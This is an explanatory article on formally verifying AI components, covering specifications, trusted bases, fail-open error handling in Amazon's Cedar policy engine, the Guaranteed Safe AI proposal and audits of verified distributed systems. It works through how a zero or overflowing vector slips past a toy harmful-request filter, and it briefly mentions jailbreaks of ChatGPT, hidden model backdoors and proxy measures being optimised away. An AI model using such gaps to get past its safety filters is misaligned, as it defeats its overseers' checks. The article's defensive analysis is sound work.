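# What formal verification of AI components shows when tests are few and errors are not handled

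## What proofs, tests and error handling each establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program or neural network meets a written specification. Engineers first used it mainly where a software fault could kill people, and later on compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries. They now also use it on parts of AI systems: image classifiers, the ordinary software around a model, and code written by a language model.

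Much of software's dependability comes from two older practices, testing and error handling, and a proof replaces neither. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Error handling is the code and underlying rules that determine what a system does after an invalid input, a failed call or an exhausted resource.

### Specifications and proofs

A proof needs a *specification*, the precise statement of what the program or network must do. For a single routine it usually has two halves. The *precondition* is what must hold before the routine runs, and the *postcondition* is what must hold when it finishes. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)*, give the example of a square-root routine. Its precondition is that x ≥ 0. Its postcondition is that the result r is not negative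 and that r² differs from x by no more than a tolerance the caller has chosen. In general form the claim is:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, M(x)) holds.

P is the precondition, Q the postcondition, and M(x) the result that a mathematical model of the program gives for x.

A *verifier* is a tool that checks or constructs such a proof. It splits the claim into *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all hold for the proof to succeed. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a routine, simplified from encryption code, that finds the remainder of x after division by 3,329 without dividing. The routine multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times that quotient from x. The precondition is that x is below 6,658, twice the divisor. Lean,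 a programming language with a built-in proof checker, leaves three obligations: the second multiplication must not overflow, the subtraction must not go below zero, and the result must be the right remainder.

The theorem does not cover values of x of 6,658 or more. By the constants in the code, the routine still gives correct remainders until x reaches 2,173,836, where the quotient is one too large and the subtraction goes below zero. A tester who tried a few values just past the theorem's limit would therefore find no errors.

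A proof also does not show that the specification was the right one. The developers of seL4, a small verified operating-system kernel, warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026) defines correctness as adherence to the specification and asks when a correct program is also secure. The extreme case is a *vacuous proof*, which is valid but proves a statement that constrains little or nothing, for example because its precondition can never hold.

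### What a proof rests on

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proven is true. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier that is sound in theory may be unsound in use because its implementation can contain bugs. A sound verifier may also fail to reach an answer. Huang and colleagues stress that a failed proof attempt does not show that the program is wrong, only that the tool could not decide.

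Every proof depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything the proof assumes to work correctly. The one that Ho and colleagues publish includes the Rust compiler, the two programs that translate Rust code into Lean, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, and hand-written descriptions of processor instructions. They also trust callers to respect their code's preconditions. Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the proof of the verified cryptographic library HACL* therefore concerns the source code and does not carry over unconditionally to the executable that users run.

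The *verification boundary* is the line between code that a machine-checked proof covers and code that people trust without one. This line can fall within a single program. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code that a kernel programmer would normally count as part of the kernel. A memory error in an unverified module can also corrupt the data of a verified one, which may then fail in ways its proof had excluded, as Agten, Jacobs and Piessens describe in *Sound Modular Verification of C Code Executing in an Unverified Context*.

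### What a test adds

A test establishes that Q(x₁, S(x₁)) holds for one input x₁, where S is the real system, including the compiler, libraries, hardware and configuration that the proof assumes work correctly. This result is narrower than the proof's but more solid, because the proof's universal claim is about the model M. Applying that claim to S requires assuming that S behaves like M, and running S is the most direct way to check that assumption.

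One failed test proves that a system is wrong, but no number of passed tests proves that it will handle an untested input correctly. A completed proof does establish correctness for every permitted input, though a failed attempt at a proof doesn't show whether the system is right or wrong.

*Test coverage* can refer to several measures of how much a set of tests exercises. Code coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. Input coverage is how much of the range of possible inputs they sample, and requirement coverage is the share of written requirements that at least one test addresses. These measures can differ widely. The remainder routine has no branches, so a single test with x = 5 gives 100 per cent code coverage while trying only one of the 6,658 permitted inputs. A requirement that nobody wrote down cannot lower requirement coverage. None of these measures accounts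 for how often each input occurs in service (the *operational profile*).

Tests can easily miss error-handling code, partly because of how test generators produce inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. If a generator makes up rules, data and requests independently, most combinations are nonsense, so the tests run the error-handling code repeatedly and hardly touch the core logic. If it produces only well-formed rules, the tests reach the core logic but never the error-handling code. The Cedar team therefore uses two generators. One produces well-formed rules, and the other produces rules that always refer to users, actions and fields that exist but may combine them wrongly, for example by applying "less than" to two users.

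### What error handling has to supply

A precondition is a requirement that a function's caller must meet, and an unverified caller might fail to meet it. The manual for Verus, a verifier for Rust, therefore advises in *Calling verified code from unverified code* that functions open to outside callers should ideally have no preconditions. Where one is unavoidable, the programmer can put a wrapper around the function. In the manual's example, the inner function fetches item i from a list and requires i to be smaller than the list's length. The wrapper tests this while the program runs, returning the item if i is in range and an explicit "none" otherwise. The verifier checks that the wrapper's test is strong enough to guarantee the inner function's precondition.

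In *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, Cok and Leino build the same requirement into the specification language. Their construct requires a routine to check the condition itself and, if it does not hold, to raise an error and change nothing else. The verifier must then prove that the routine does so. They think this matters because tests are less likely to thoroughly cover the branches that raise these errors.

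The most important thing about a check that guards an action is whether an error makes it let the action through (*fail-open*) or stop it (*fail-closed*). MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as *CWE-636* and gives the example of a network switch. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start to broadcast traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's. The usual motive for failing open, according to MITRE, is to keep the product working and so minimise support costs. But if a check fails closed, a fault in it halts legitimate work. Someone has to choose between the two, because a proof limited to valid inputs does not determine what the check should do after an error.

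### Three kinds of AI component

A trained neural network is the hardest of the three to specify. Nobody can write down a formula for "this picture contains a cat", so there is no full postcondition to prove. Researchers prove relations between regions of input and output instead. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions: for every input that meets the first, the network's output must meet the second. The most common example is *local robustness*. Choose an input x₀ and a distance ε. The network is locally robust there if:

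for all x within distance ε of x₀, the label of x equals the label of x₀.

With images, distance often means the largest change to any one pixel, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

A toy example shows how a verifier can settle this without trying every x. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the network's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by 3a − 2b. At x₀ = (0.5, 0.3) this margin is 0.9, so the label is "cat". With ε = 0.1, the worst point in the region is a = 0.4, b = 0.4, where the margin is still 0.4, so every image in the region is labeled "cat". With ε = 0.2, the worst point has a margin of −0.1, so it is a counterexample.

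Real networks have many nonlinear layers, and the verifier often computes only a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound still proves robustness, but a negative one may only mean that the bound is loose. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore gives a verifier three possible results: robust, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the network's label is correct. If the network mislabels x₀, the proof shows that it gives the same wrong label to the whole neighbourhood.

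Established verification methods apply directly to the ordinary software around a network, which loads and resizes images, passes messages, checks permissions and carries out decisions. They typically prove that the code computes the specified function, never reads or writes memory it should not, never crashes, and always finishes.

Software written by a language model can have all the same properties, and a verifier treats it no differently. The difference is who wrote each piece. Ho and colleagues let AI agents write their proofs without having to trust the agents, because Lean checks every step independently. Experts still review the specifications, because Lean would not catch an error there. AWS has a language model write the rules themselves. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an administrator describes in plain English what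 an agent may do, a model translates the description into Cedar, and automated analysis then looks for rules that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. This analysis catches many mistakes, but it cannot establish that a sensible-looking rule is the one the administrator intended.

### The six parts of a verification claim

A claim that a component is verified is complete only if it specifies the artefact, the property, the inputs covered, the assumptions about the environment, the checker, and what happens when an input is outside the covered range or an assumption fails. *Pre-QED* (2026) contains a nearly complete claim: for every input smaller than 64 MB, a program called in a fixed way terminates normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, under every modelled response of the operating system, given a small trusted base. The claim leaves out what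 the program does with inputs of 64 MB or more.

The table fills in the form for an image classifier and for a filter that permits or blocks an agent's actions. The filter follows the design of Policy, a component of AWS's agent platform AgentCore. AWS made Policy generally available on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each call the agent makes to a tool and checks it against rules written in Cedar.

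| Part of the claim | Image classifier | Filter on an agent's tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The network as a mathematical function with exact real numbers | A Lean model of Cedar's decision procedure |
| Property | The label equals the label of x₀ | If any "forbid" rule applies, deny; if no "permit" rule applies, deny |
| Inputs covered | All images within ε of x₀ | All requests, rule sets and data that the model can represent |
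| Assumptions about the environment | The deployed network behaves like the mathematical one; earlier software delivers the image intact | The production engine behaves like the model; every tool call goes through the gateway; identities and request data are genuine |
| Checker | A neural network verifier | Lean |
| Outside the claim | Blank, unless the designers add a rule | Cedar skips a rule that produces an error; the gateway's designers must settle the rest |

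With few tests, the fourth row goes unchecked. For the classifier, the function on paper may differ from the *deployed network*, which a particular machine computes with its own number format, software and order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the two because computers round their arithmetic. For the filter, the theorems are about the Lean model, but customers run a separate engine written in Rust. The Cedar team checks whether the two agree by giving both the same generated inputs and comparing their answers.

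The sixth row is blank when error handling is missing. A classifier returns a label for whatever it receives, including a black frame from a broken camera. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that tools for verifying the whole input space do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle, so designers verify the neighbourhoods of a chosen set of images. An image the system receives in service may lie outside all of these neighbourhoods. Unless someone has written a rule for that case, such as handing over to a person, the system treats the unproven label like a proven one.

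The filter also has gaps in its second row, because the proof covers the engine but not the rules, which the customer writes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule it prints has the condition "amount < 500", so an engine that works perfectly will refuse a refund of exactly $500.

The sixth row of the filter is more dangerous. When a rule refers to a field that the request lacks, evaluation ends in an error, and Cedar's authorizer ignores that rule. Ignoring a "permit" rule fails closed because the default is to deny, but ignoring a "forbid" rule fails open if some "permit" rule applies. In an example from the blog One Cloud Please, one rule permits connections in general, and another forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless the field "viaAdminNetwork" is true. When a call comes from elsewhere, the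 application omits that field instead of setting it to false, so the "forbid" rule errors, Cedar ignores it, and the outsider gets in. The theorem that "forbid" overrides "permit" still holds, because a rule that ends in an error does not count as applying.

Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because, if every error caused a denial, a mistake in the 101st rule could make an application that ran well on 100 rules refuse every request. Cedar offers two safeguards. Its validator compares rules with a declared data format and flags any optional field that a rule uses without first checking that it is there. The authorizer also reports errors alongside its decision, so an application can refuse a request when a rule has failed. Both work only if the customer uses them correctly. If the data format wrongly lists an optional field as always present, the application ignores the error report,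 and every test includes the field, then the validator flags nothing, every test passes and the endpoint stays open.

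## Theory: what a valid proof leaves open

### Hoare triples

Computer scientists write the claim "if P holds before program C runs, then Q holds when C finishes" as a *Hoare triple*:

{P} C {Q}

McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Turing proved a small program correct in 1948 and that von Neumann proved another. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, gave the method its general form, which is to attach a statement to each link in the program's flow of control and show that the statement is true whenever execution passes along that link. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned Floyd's method for flowcharts into rules for program text.

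Hoare illustrates the rules with a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. All its numbers are non-negative integers. The program sets r to x and q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For x = 17 and y = 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. These final values satisfy 17 = 2 + 5 × 3.

The proof uses the equation x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because r decreases by y and y × q increases by y. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r is less than y. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that if the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r < y.

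The theorem has no precondition, so it also covers y = 0, where the program subtracts 0 from r forever. The theorem is still true, because a Hoare triple only states what holds provided "that the program successfully terminates". It even implies that the program cannot finish when y = 0, because it would have to finish with r < 0, and no permitted r is negative.

A triple with that proviso expresses *partial correctness*, meaning that if the program finishes, its result is right. *Total correctness* adds that the program does finish. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's method to prove both at once. The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever. Here that quantity is r, which falls only if y is greater than 0, so the termination proof fails without the precondition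 y > 0.

With the new precondition, the triple guarantees nothing about what the program does when y = 0. A version that deleted the user's files in that case would also satisfy it.

Logics also differ on which failures count as violations when the precondition holds. Hoare treats running out of storage, time or number range as ways of failing to terminate, so none of them contradicts a triple. He thought it was probably better to prove conditional correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning if it had to abandon the program. Separation logic, developed later for programs that manage their own memory, counts some crashes as violations.

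| What happens although P holds | Hoare's logic of 1969 | Separation logic in its usual form | Total correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program loops forever | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| The program crashes | No violation | Violation, if the cause is a bad memory access | Violation |
| Memory runs out | No violation | Cannot happen, because the model's memory is unlimited | Violation only if the model limits memory |

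Two teams can therefore both report a proved triple for the same code and have established different things about a server that hangs.

### Where a specification can put an error

Somebody has to decide what the division program does when y = 0. The simplest specification excludes this case with the precondition y > 0. The program's proof then does not cover y = 0, and the caller must check that y > 0.

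A specification can instead make the error an ordinary result. The routine accepts every y and returns either a quotient or "none", as the wrapper in the Verus manual does. In Rust, the compiler rejects code that uses such a result as a number without handling "none". The programmer still has to decide what the calling code does with "none", and the compiler accepts code that replaces it with 0 and continues.

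The remaining option is to add a second postcondition that applies when the routine raises an exception, such as "if y = 0, the routine raises a division error and changes nothing". Cok and Leino's construct can express this. The postcondition specifies the program's state after the exception, but the caller must still catch the exception and handle it. If no part of the program catches it, the program usually stops, and the outcome depends on how the surrounding system handles a component that has stopped responding.

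When a result is too large for the machine to represent, computer arithmetic often produces another number. Hoare compares three rules for this overflow on a toy machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the first, 3 + 1 has no result and the program never completes. Under the second, the result is 3, the largest number available. Under the third, it wraps round to 0. Hoare's nine basic axioms, such as x + y = y + x, hold under all three rules, so a proof that uses only those axioms is valid whichever rule the machine follows. But the program's behavior still depends on the rule. If the number counts failed logins, the fourth failure prevents the program from completing under the first rule, leaves the count at 3 under the second, and resets it to 0 under the third.

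### A filter that lets a zero vector through

Neural networks compute in floating-point arithmetic, which has an error value called NaN, for "not a number". Dividing 0 by 0 produces NaN, and the program normally keeps running. NaN is neither larger nor smaller than anything, so the comparisons "NaN > 0.5" and "NaN < 0.5" are both false.

Consider a filter that screens requests to an AI agent. An encoder turns each request into a vector v, which is a list of numbers. The filter measures how closely v points in the same direction as w, a vector of length 1 that represents harmful requests:

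score = (w · v) / ‖v‖

Here w · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The filter blocks the request if the score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise permits it.

Let w be (1, 0). The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and scores 3/5 = 0.6, so the filter blocks it. The vector (0, 1) scores 0, so the filter permits it. These two tests execute every line and both branches. The vector (0, 0), which might come from an empty message or a failed encoder, scores 0/0. In Rust, Java and the usual numerical libraries for Python, that is NaN. "NaN > 0.5" is false, and the request passes. (Plain Python raises an exception instead, so the outcome there depends on who catches it.)

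A proof can miss this in at least two ways. First, Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero to give 0, so that every division has a value. In a Lean model over the real numbers, a developer can prove with no precondition that the filter blocks v exactly when the score exceeds 0.5. The zero vector scores 0 in this model and passes. Second, a verifier that treats division by zero as an error would require a proof that the length is not zero. The developer adds that as a precondition and the proof succeeds, but the unverified code that calls the filter never checks it.

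A very long vector can cause a different error. Suppose the filter uses 32-bit numbers, whose maximum is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and v is (10²⁰, 0). Its exact score is 1, so the filter should block the request. But squaring the first entry gives 10⁴⁰, which the machine replaces with infinity. The computed length is then infinite, the score is 0, and the request passes. The precondition "length is not zero" does not exclude this vector.

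The two vectors call for different corrections. For the zero vector, the Lean model and the running filter both permit the request. The proof describes the filter accurately, but the specification requires the wrong behavior. For the long vector, the model blocks the request but the machine permits it, so the assumption that the machine behaves like the model is false.

One quick repair is to reverse the test, so that the filter permits a request if its score is at most 0.5 and otherwise blocks it. "NaN ≤ 0.5" is false, so the filter now blocks the zero vector. Over the real numbers, the old and new versions are the same function, so anything proved about one over the reals also holds for the other. The long vector still gets through, because its computed score is an ordinary 0.

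A fuller repair drops the precondition and specifies the values that the machine actually computes. Suppose the encoder normally produces vectors with lengths between 0.1 and 10. The new specification is:

for every v, the filter permits v exactly when 0.001 ≤ L ≤ 1,000 and s ≤ 0.5,

where L is the computed length and s the computed score. Any NaN or infinity makes one of these comparisons false, and the filter blocks the request. The words "exactly when" matter too. If the specification had "only when" instead, a filter that blocked everything would satisfy it.

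| Vector v | Exact score | Computed score | Original filter | Repaired filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Blocks | Blocks |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Permits | Permits |
| (0, 0) | Undefined | NaN | Permits | Blocks |
| (10²⁰, 0) | 1 | 0 | Permits | Blocks |

Within the limits on length, rounding changes the score only slightly, so a proof over real numbers is again a good guide except very close to 0.5. The filter now fails closed, with the drawback that it rejects empty messages and, if the encoder breaks and returns only zeros, rejects every message. The repair covers only decisions the filter reaches. If the filter crashes or takes too long, the gateway that called it must block the request, and that rule belongs in the gateway's specification.

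### Vacuous proofs and wrong specifications

Under Hoare's rules, strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition of a proved triple yields another theorem. Either change, taken far enough, makes the proof vacuous.

Suppose the filter's developers think of scores as percentages and write the specification "if the score exceeds 50, block the request". No score can exceed 1, because w has length 1, so a filter that permits every request meets the specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept the proof. A weak postcondition can rule out almost as little. A sorting routine that only has to return a list in ascending order can return an empty list every time. Tools can detect many vacuous proofs, for example by searching for an input that satisfies the condition, and there are more specifications to check now that language models also write them.

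A specification can constrain a program tightly and still be the wrong one. The repaired filter's specification does not show that requests scoring above 0.5 are the harmful ones. Proving that would require a formal definition of "harmful", which would be another specification that might not match what people mean by the word. Adding more definitions does not remove the problem, because a proof can only relate formal statements to each other, and the last definition would still have to be compared with an informal need.

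Hoare says a program's most important property is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and he offers his method for cases where those intentions "can be described rigorously". A practitioner with ten years' experience of statistical software was less hopeful in a *Letter to the Editor* of *Communications of the ACM* (1979). The practitioner distinguished bugs in a program from errors in its specification, or more commonly in the specification of a system of many programs, and could not recall any instance in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. A proof can rule out the bugs, but finding the specification errors takes people who know what the system is for. Concrete cases such as the empty message help them more than rereading the formula.

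### The dispute over program proofs

The reader was siding with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whose *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* had appeared in the same journal in May 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read its proof, teach it, use it and find it connected to things they already know, and that a written proof alone does not settle a question. In their view, a proof about a program cannot go through this process or raise anyone's confidence, because it is a long chain of formal steps that nobody wants to read. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would return "not verified" every time for real programs, because such programs are so complex and so certain to contain imperfections.

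Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a wholly unrealistic idea of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

The prediction about scale was too strong, since seL4 and HACL* are real programs with completed proofs. The argument about readers still holds for the specification, but a small program can now check the proof, as Lean did for Ho and colleagues. People gain confidence in the specification as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, by reading it, using it, questioning it and finding its mistakes.

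*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) raises a more basic objection. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. A program running on a machine is what Fetzer calls a causal model of that structure, and logic alone cannot settle what the machine will do, because that depends on physical cause and effect. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

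The article angered people in the field. In a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*, critics called it unserious and denied that verification had ever aimed at an absolute guarantee. Hoare's paper partly supports both sides. It opens by claiming that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it in any given environment, very close to the view Fetzer attacked. Later, Hoare makes correctness conditional on an implementation that obeys the axioms and says the resulting confidence is limited by "the reliability of the electronics".

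Fetzer was right that no theorem about a model is a theorem about a machine, but the theorem is still useful because, as Hoare had already explained, its proof can show which properties of the machine a program depends on. If a program depends on a particular overflow rule, an attempt to prove it correct from machine-independent axioms will fail. The programmer must then either rewrite the program or state the rule as a precondition. Anyone who later moves the program to another machine can see from the proof which parts need attention. Similarly, a proof of the repaired filter would list the floating-point rules it relies on, and an engineer could test whether a given chip and compiler follow them.

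### Guaranteed safe AI

Hoare's postconditions describe a program's variables. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for postconditions about the world, such as a limit on the probability that an AI system's actions injure someone. It argues that developers of a sufficiently dangerous AI system should have to show that it meets standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

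They begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence of a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An attacker may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

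The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues set a condition for each component:

- The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
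- The verifier must supply a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a comparable assurance.
- The world model must cover every possible future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of predicting too many.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. *Fuzzing*, running a system on very many generated inputs to find failures, reaches only levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a formula gives how much possible behaviour a finite run has left unexamined. At level 9, the verifier proves that the true probability of failure is no higher than a stated number.

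All of this holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90 per cent. With ε = 0.001, it is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is valid. ε has to be estimated from observations of the world, so a formal guarantee of this kind still depends partly on tests.

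To handle errors, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in service for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the system if any appear. Switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be unsafe, so a trustworthy backup must take over and bring the car to a safe state. The backup needs its own, more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. Operators could also run a system only for a fixed period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless they verify it again.

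Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone who uses a world model must still show that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort working out the threats directly. He adds that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant".

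The point about real numbers holds for the filter's long vector but is overstated for vectors of ordinary length, where the two kinds of arithmetic nearly agree. On size, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the verifier need not analyse the network if it can check each output before it takes effect. This avoids analysing billions of parameters, but the world model must then predict what each output would do, and Hatfield-Dodds's main objection applies to that prediction.

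Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably would itself show that accurate enough models are possible. This is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events, while a plan has to predict only one. The second, better reply is that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down for others to challenge. The defence of program proofs against Fetzer rests on the same point.

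How much this helps depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the early applications. If "certain pathogens" means sequences on a fixed list, engineers could specify the property today, because it concerns strings of letters. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a more ambitious version, which he attributes to Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, in which a machine must prove each sequence safe for humans. He points out that biologists do not even know what all human DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. They also accept that nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice from a chatbot, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system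 optimises for it.

Both sides favour a mixture of methods. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but objects to exaggerated claims about it, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to fund testing alongside their own approach.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". General AI systems then improved faster than the planners had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its tools and expand the tools instead.

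In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, his successor as programme director, Ammann, moves £18 million from training models to building those tools. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and makes society's resilience the new aim, starting with cybersecurity. She expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully. A regulator who receives a proof will also need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

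The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites applications for a small number of new projects until 31 October 2026. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. HACMS is good evidence for verifying ordinary software, where engineers can write the specification. Safeguarded AI has left the harder part of the 2024 proposal until after cybersecurity. That part requires a trustworthy model of what an AI system does to the world and an accompanying definition of harm.

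## Audits and fuzzing of formally verified software

### Three verified distributed systems

Several research groups have looked for bugs in software that already had machine-checked proofs. If the theory is right, the bugs should be in weak specifications, the trusted base and code outside the verification boundary. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Such systems are hard to write because a message between servers can arrive late, twice or never, and a server can crash halfway through a task.

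The developers had proved that their servers follow a protocol, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent. The proofs assume that a thin layer of ordinary code correctly passes messages and files between the proved code and the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, listed what the proofs took for granted, and ran the servers under a fuzzer that duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 in all:

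| System | Lines of code | Bugs in interface code | Bugs in the specification | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

IronFleet, the only system with no bugs in its interface code, also had the fewest unverified components.

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the team searched specifically for protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to cause a bug in ordinary software, but in verified code the specification or the verifier must also contain a mistake that hides the first.

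The interface code has no such protection. Five of its 11 bugs concerned messages, three concerned files, and three concerned limits on memory or message size. Nine could crash or hang a server, which is serious in systems meant to keep running when a machine fails.

### A failed system call in Verdi

One of Verdi's bugs shows how an error can remain despite a valid proof. A Verdi server logs each event to disk. After every 1,000 events, it saves a snapshot of its whole state and empties the log. When it restarts after a crash, it loads the snapshot and replays the log. A server that crashes before logging 1,000 events has no snapshot, so the recovery code has to allow for a missing snapshot file.

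The programmers treated any failure to open the snapshot as a sign that no snapshot existed. But an operating system can also refuse to open a file because it is short of memory or too many files are already open.

Suppose a server crashes after 1,200 events. The snapshot holds the effects of the first 1,000, and the log holds the last 200. On restart, the server cannot open the snapshot because too many files are open. It starts from an empty state, replays the 200 events in the log and begins to answer clients. A value that a client stored in event 400 is gone, and nobody sees an error message. After enough new events, the server writes a new snapshot over the old one, which held the machine's only copy of the missing data.

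The proof is still valid because it assumes that the recovery code returns the state the server saved. An ordinary recovery test would also pass, because the file opens on a healthy machine. Fonseca and colleagues found the bug with a test that made the call fail. To fix it, the server should start without a snapshot only if the operating system reports that the file does not exist, and stop on any other error.

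One bug in Chapar occurred even though the program caught the error. When a message was too large for a network packet, a standard library function reported the failure but left the first part of the message in its buffer. The program then added the next message to this remnant. This could produce a correctly formatted packet with contents that no client had sent, and the other servers stored it.

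Three more of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server that had been offline asked the leader for the requests it had missed. If the server was about 200 requests behind, the reply overflowed its buffer and crashed it. At about 2,500, the reply was too large to send, and the leader mishandled the resulting error and stopped answering clients. With both bugs fixed, a gap of more than 500,000 requests made the leader run out of stack memory and crash. Tests with only short outages would have missed all three bugs.

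The function that ran out of stack came from verified code. Its proof covers which log entries it returns but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues classify the bug as an interface fault because the unverified runtime supplies the stack. Someone who classified bugs by the function that crashed would count it as a bug in verified code, so the finding that no verified component failed depends partly on how one classifies bugs.

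### Weak specifications and verifiers that fail open

Networks sometimes duplicate messages, and clients resend requests when they get no answer. A server therefore has to recognise repeated requests, or it may carry out "add 1" twice. IronFleet's server recognised them, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program.

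IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the gap and that, as they understood linearizability, the property they had proved, it did not include executing each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so. The dispute was only about what a programmer who builds on IronFleet would expect the theorem to cover. Chapar's specification had a plainer bug. A check inside an "if" statement tested that statement's own condition, so it could never fail, and the proof that it always held was vacuous.

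The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program report that any program had passed, including one that asserted something false. The build program ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover inside the verifier crashed, the output contained a summary with no errors, followed by a message reporting the crash. The build program stopped reading after the summary and produced an executable. The team discovered this because the prover in the IronFleet package crashed every time. It was a 64-bit program that had been packaged with 32-bit libraries.

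A second tool failed in a similar way. If a user interrupted verification partway through, the verifier reported that the files had passed, because its error-handling code handled one type of exception and an interruption raised another. Both checks failed open. A verifier that failed closed would report failure after any unrecognised error.

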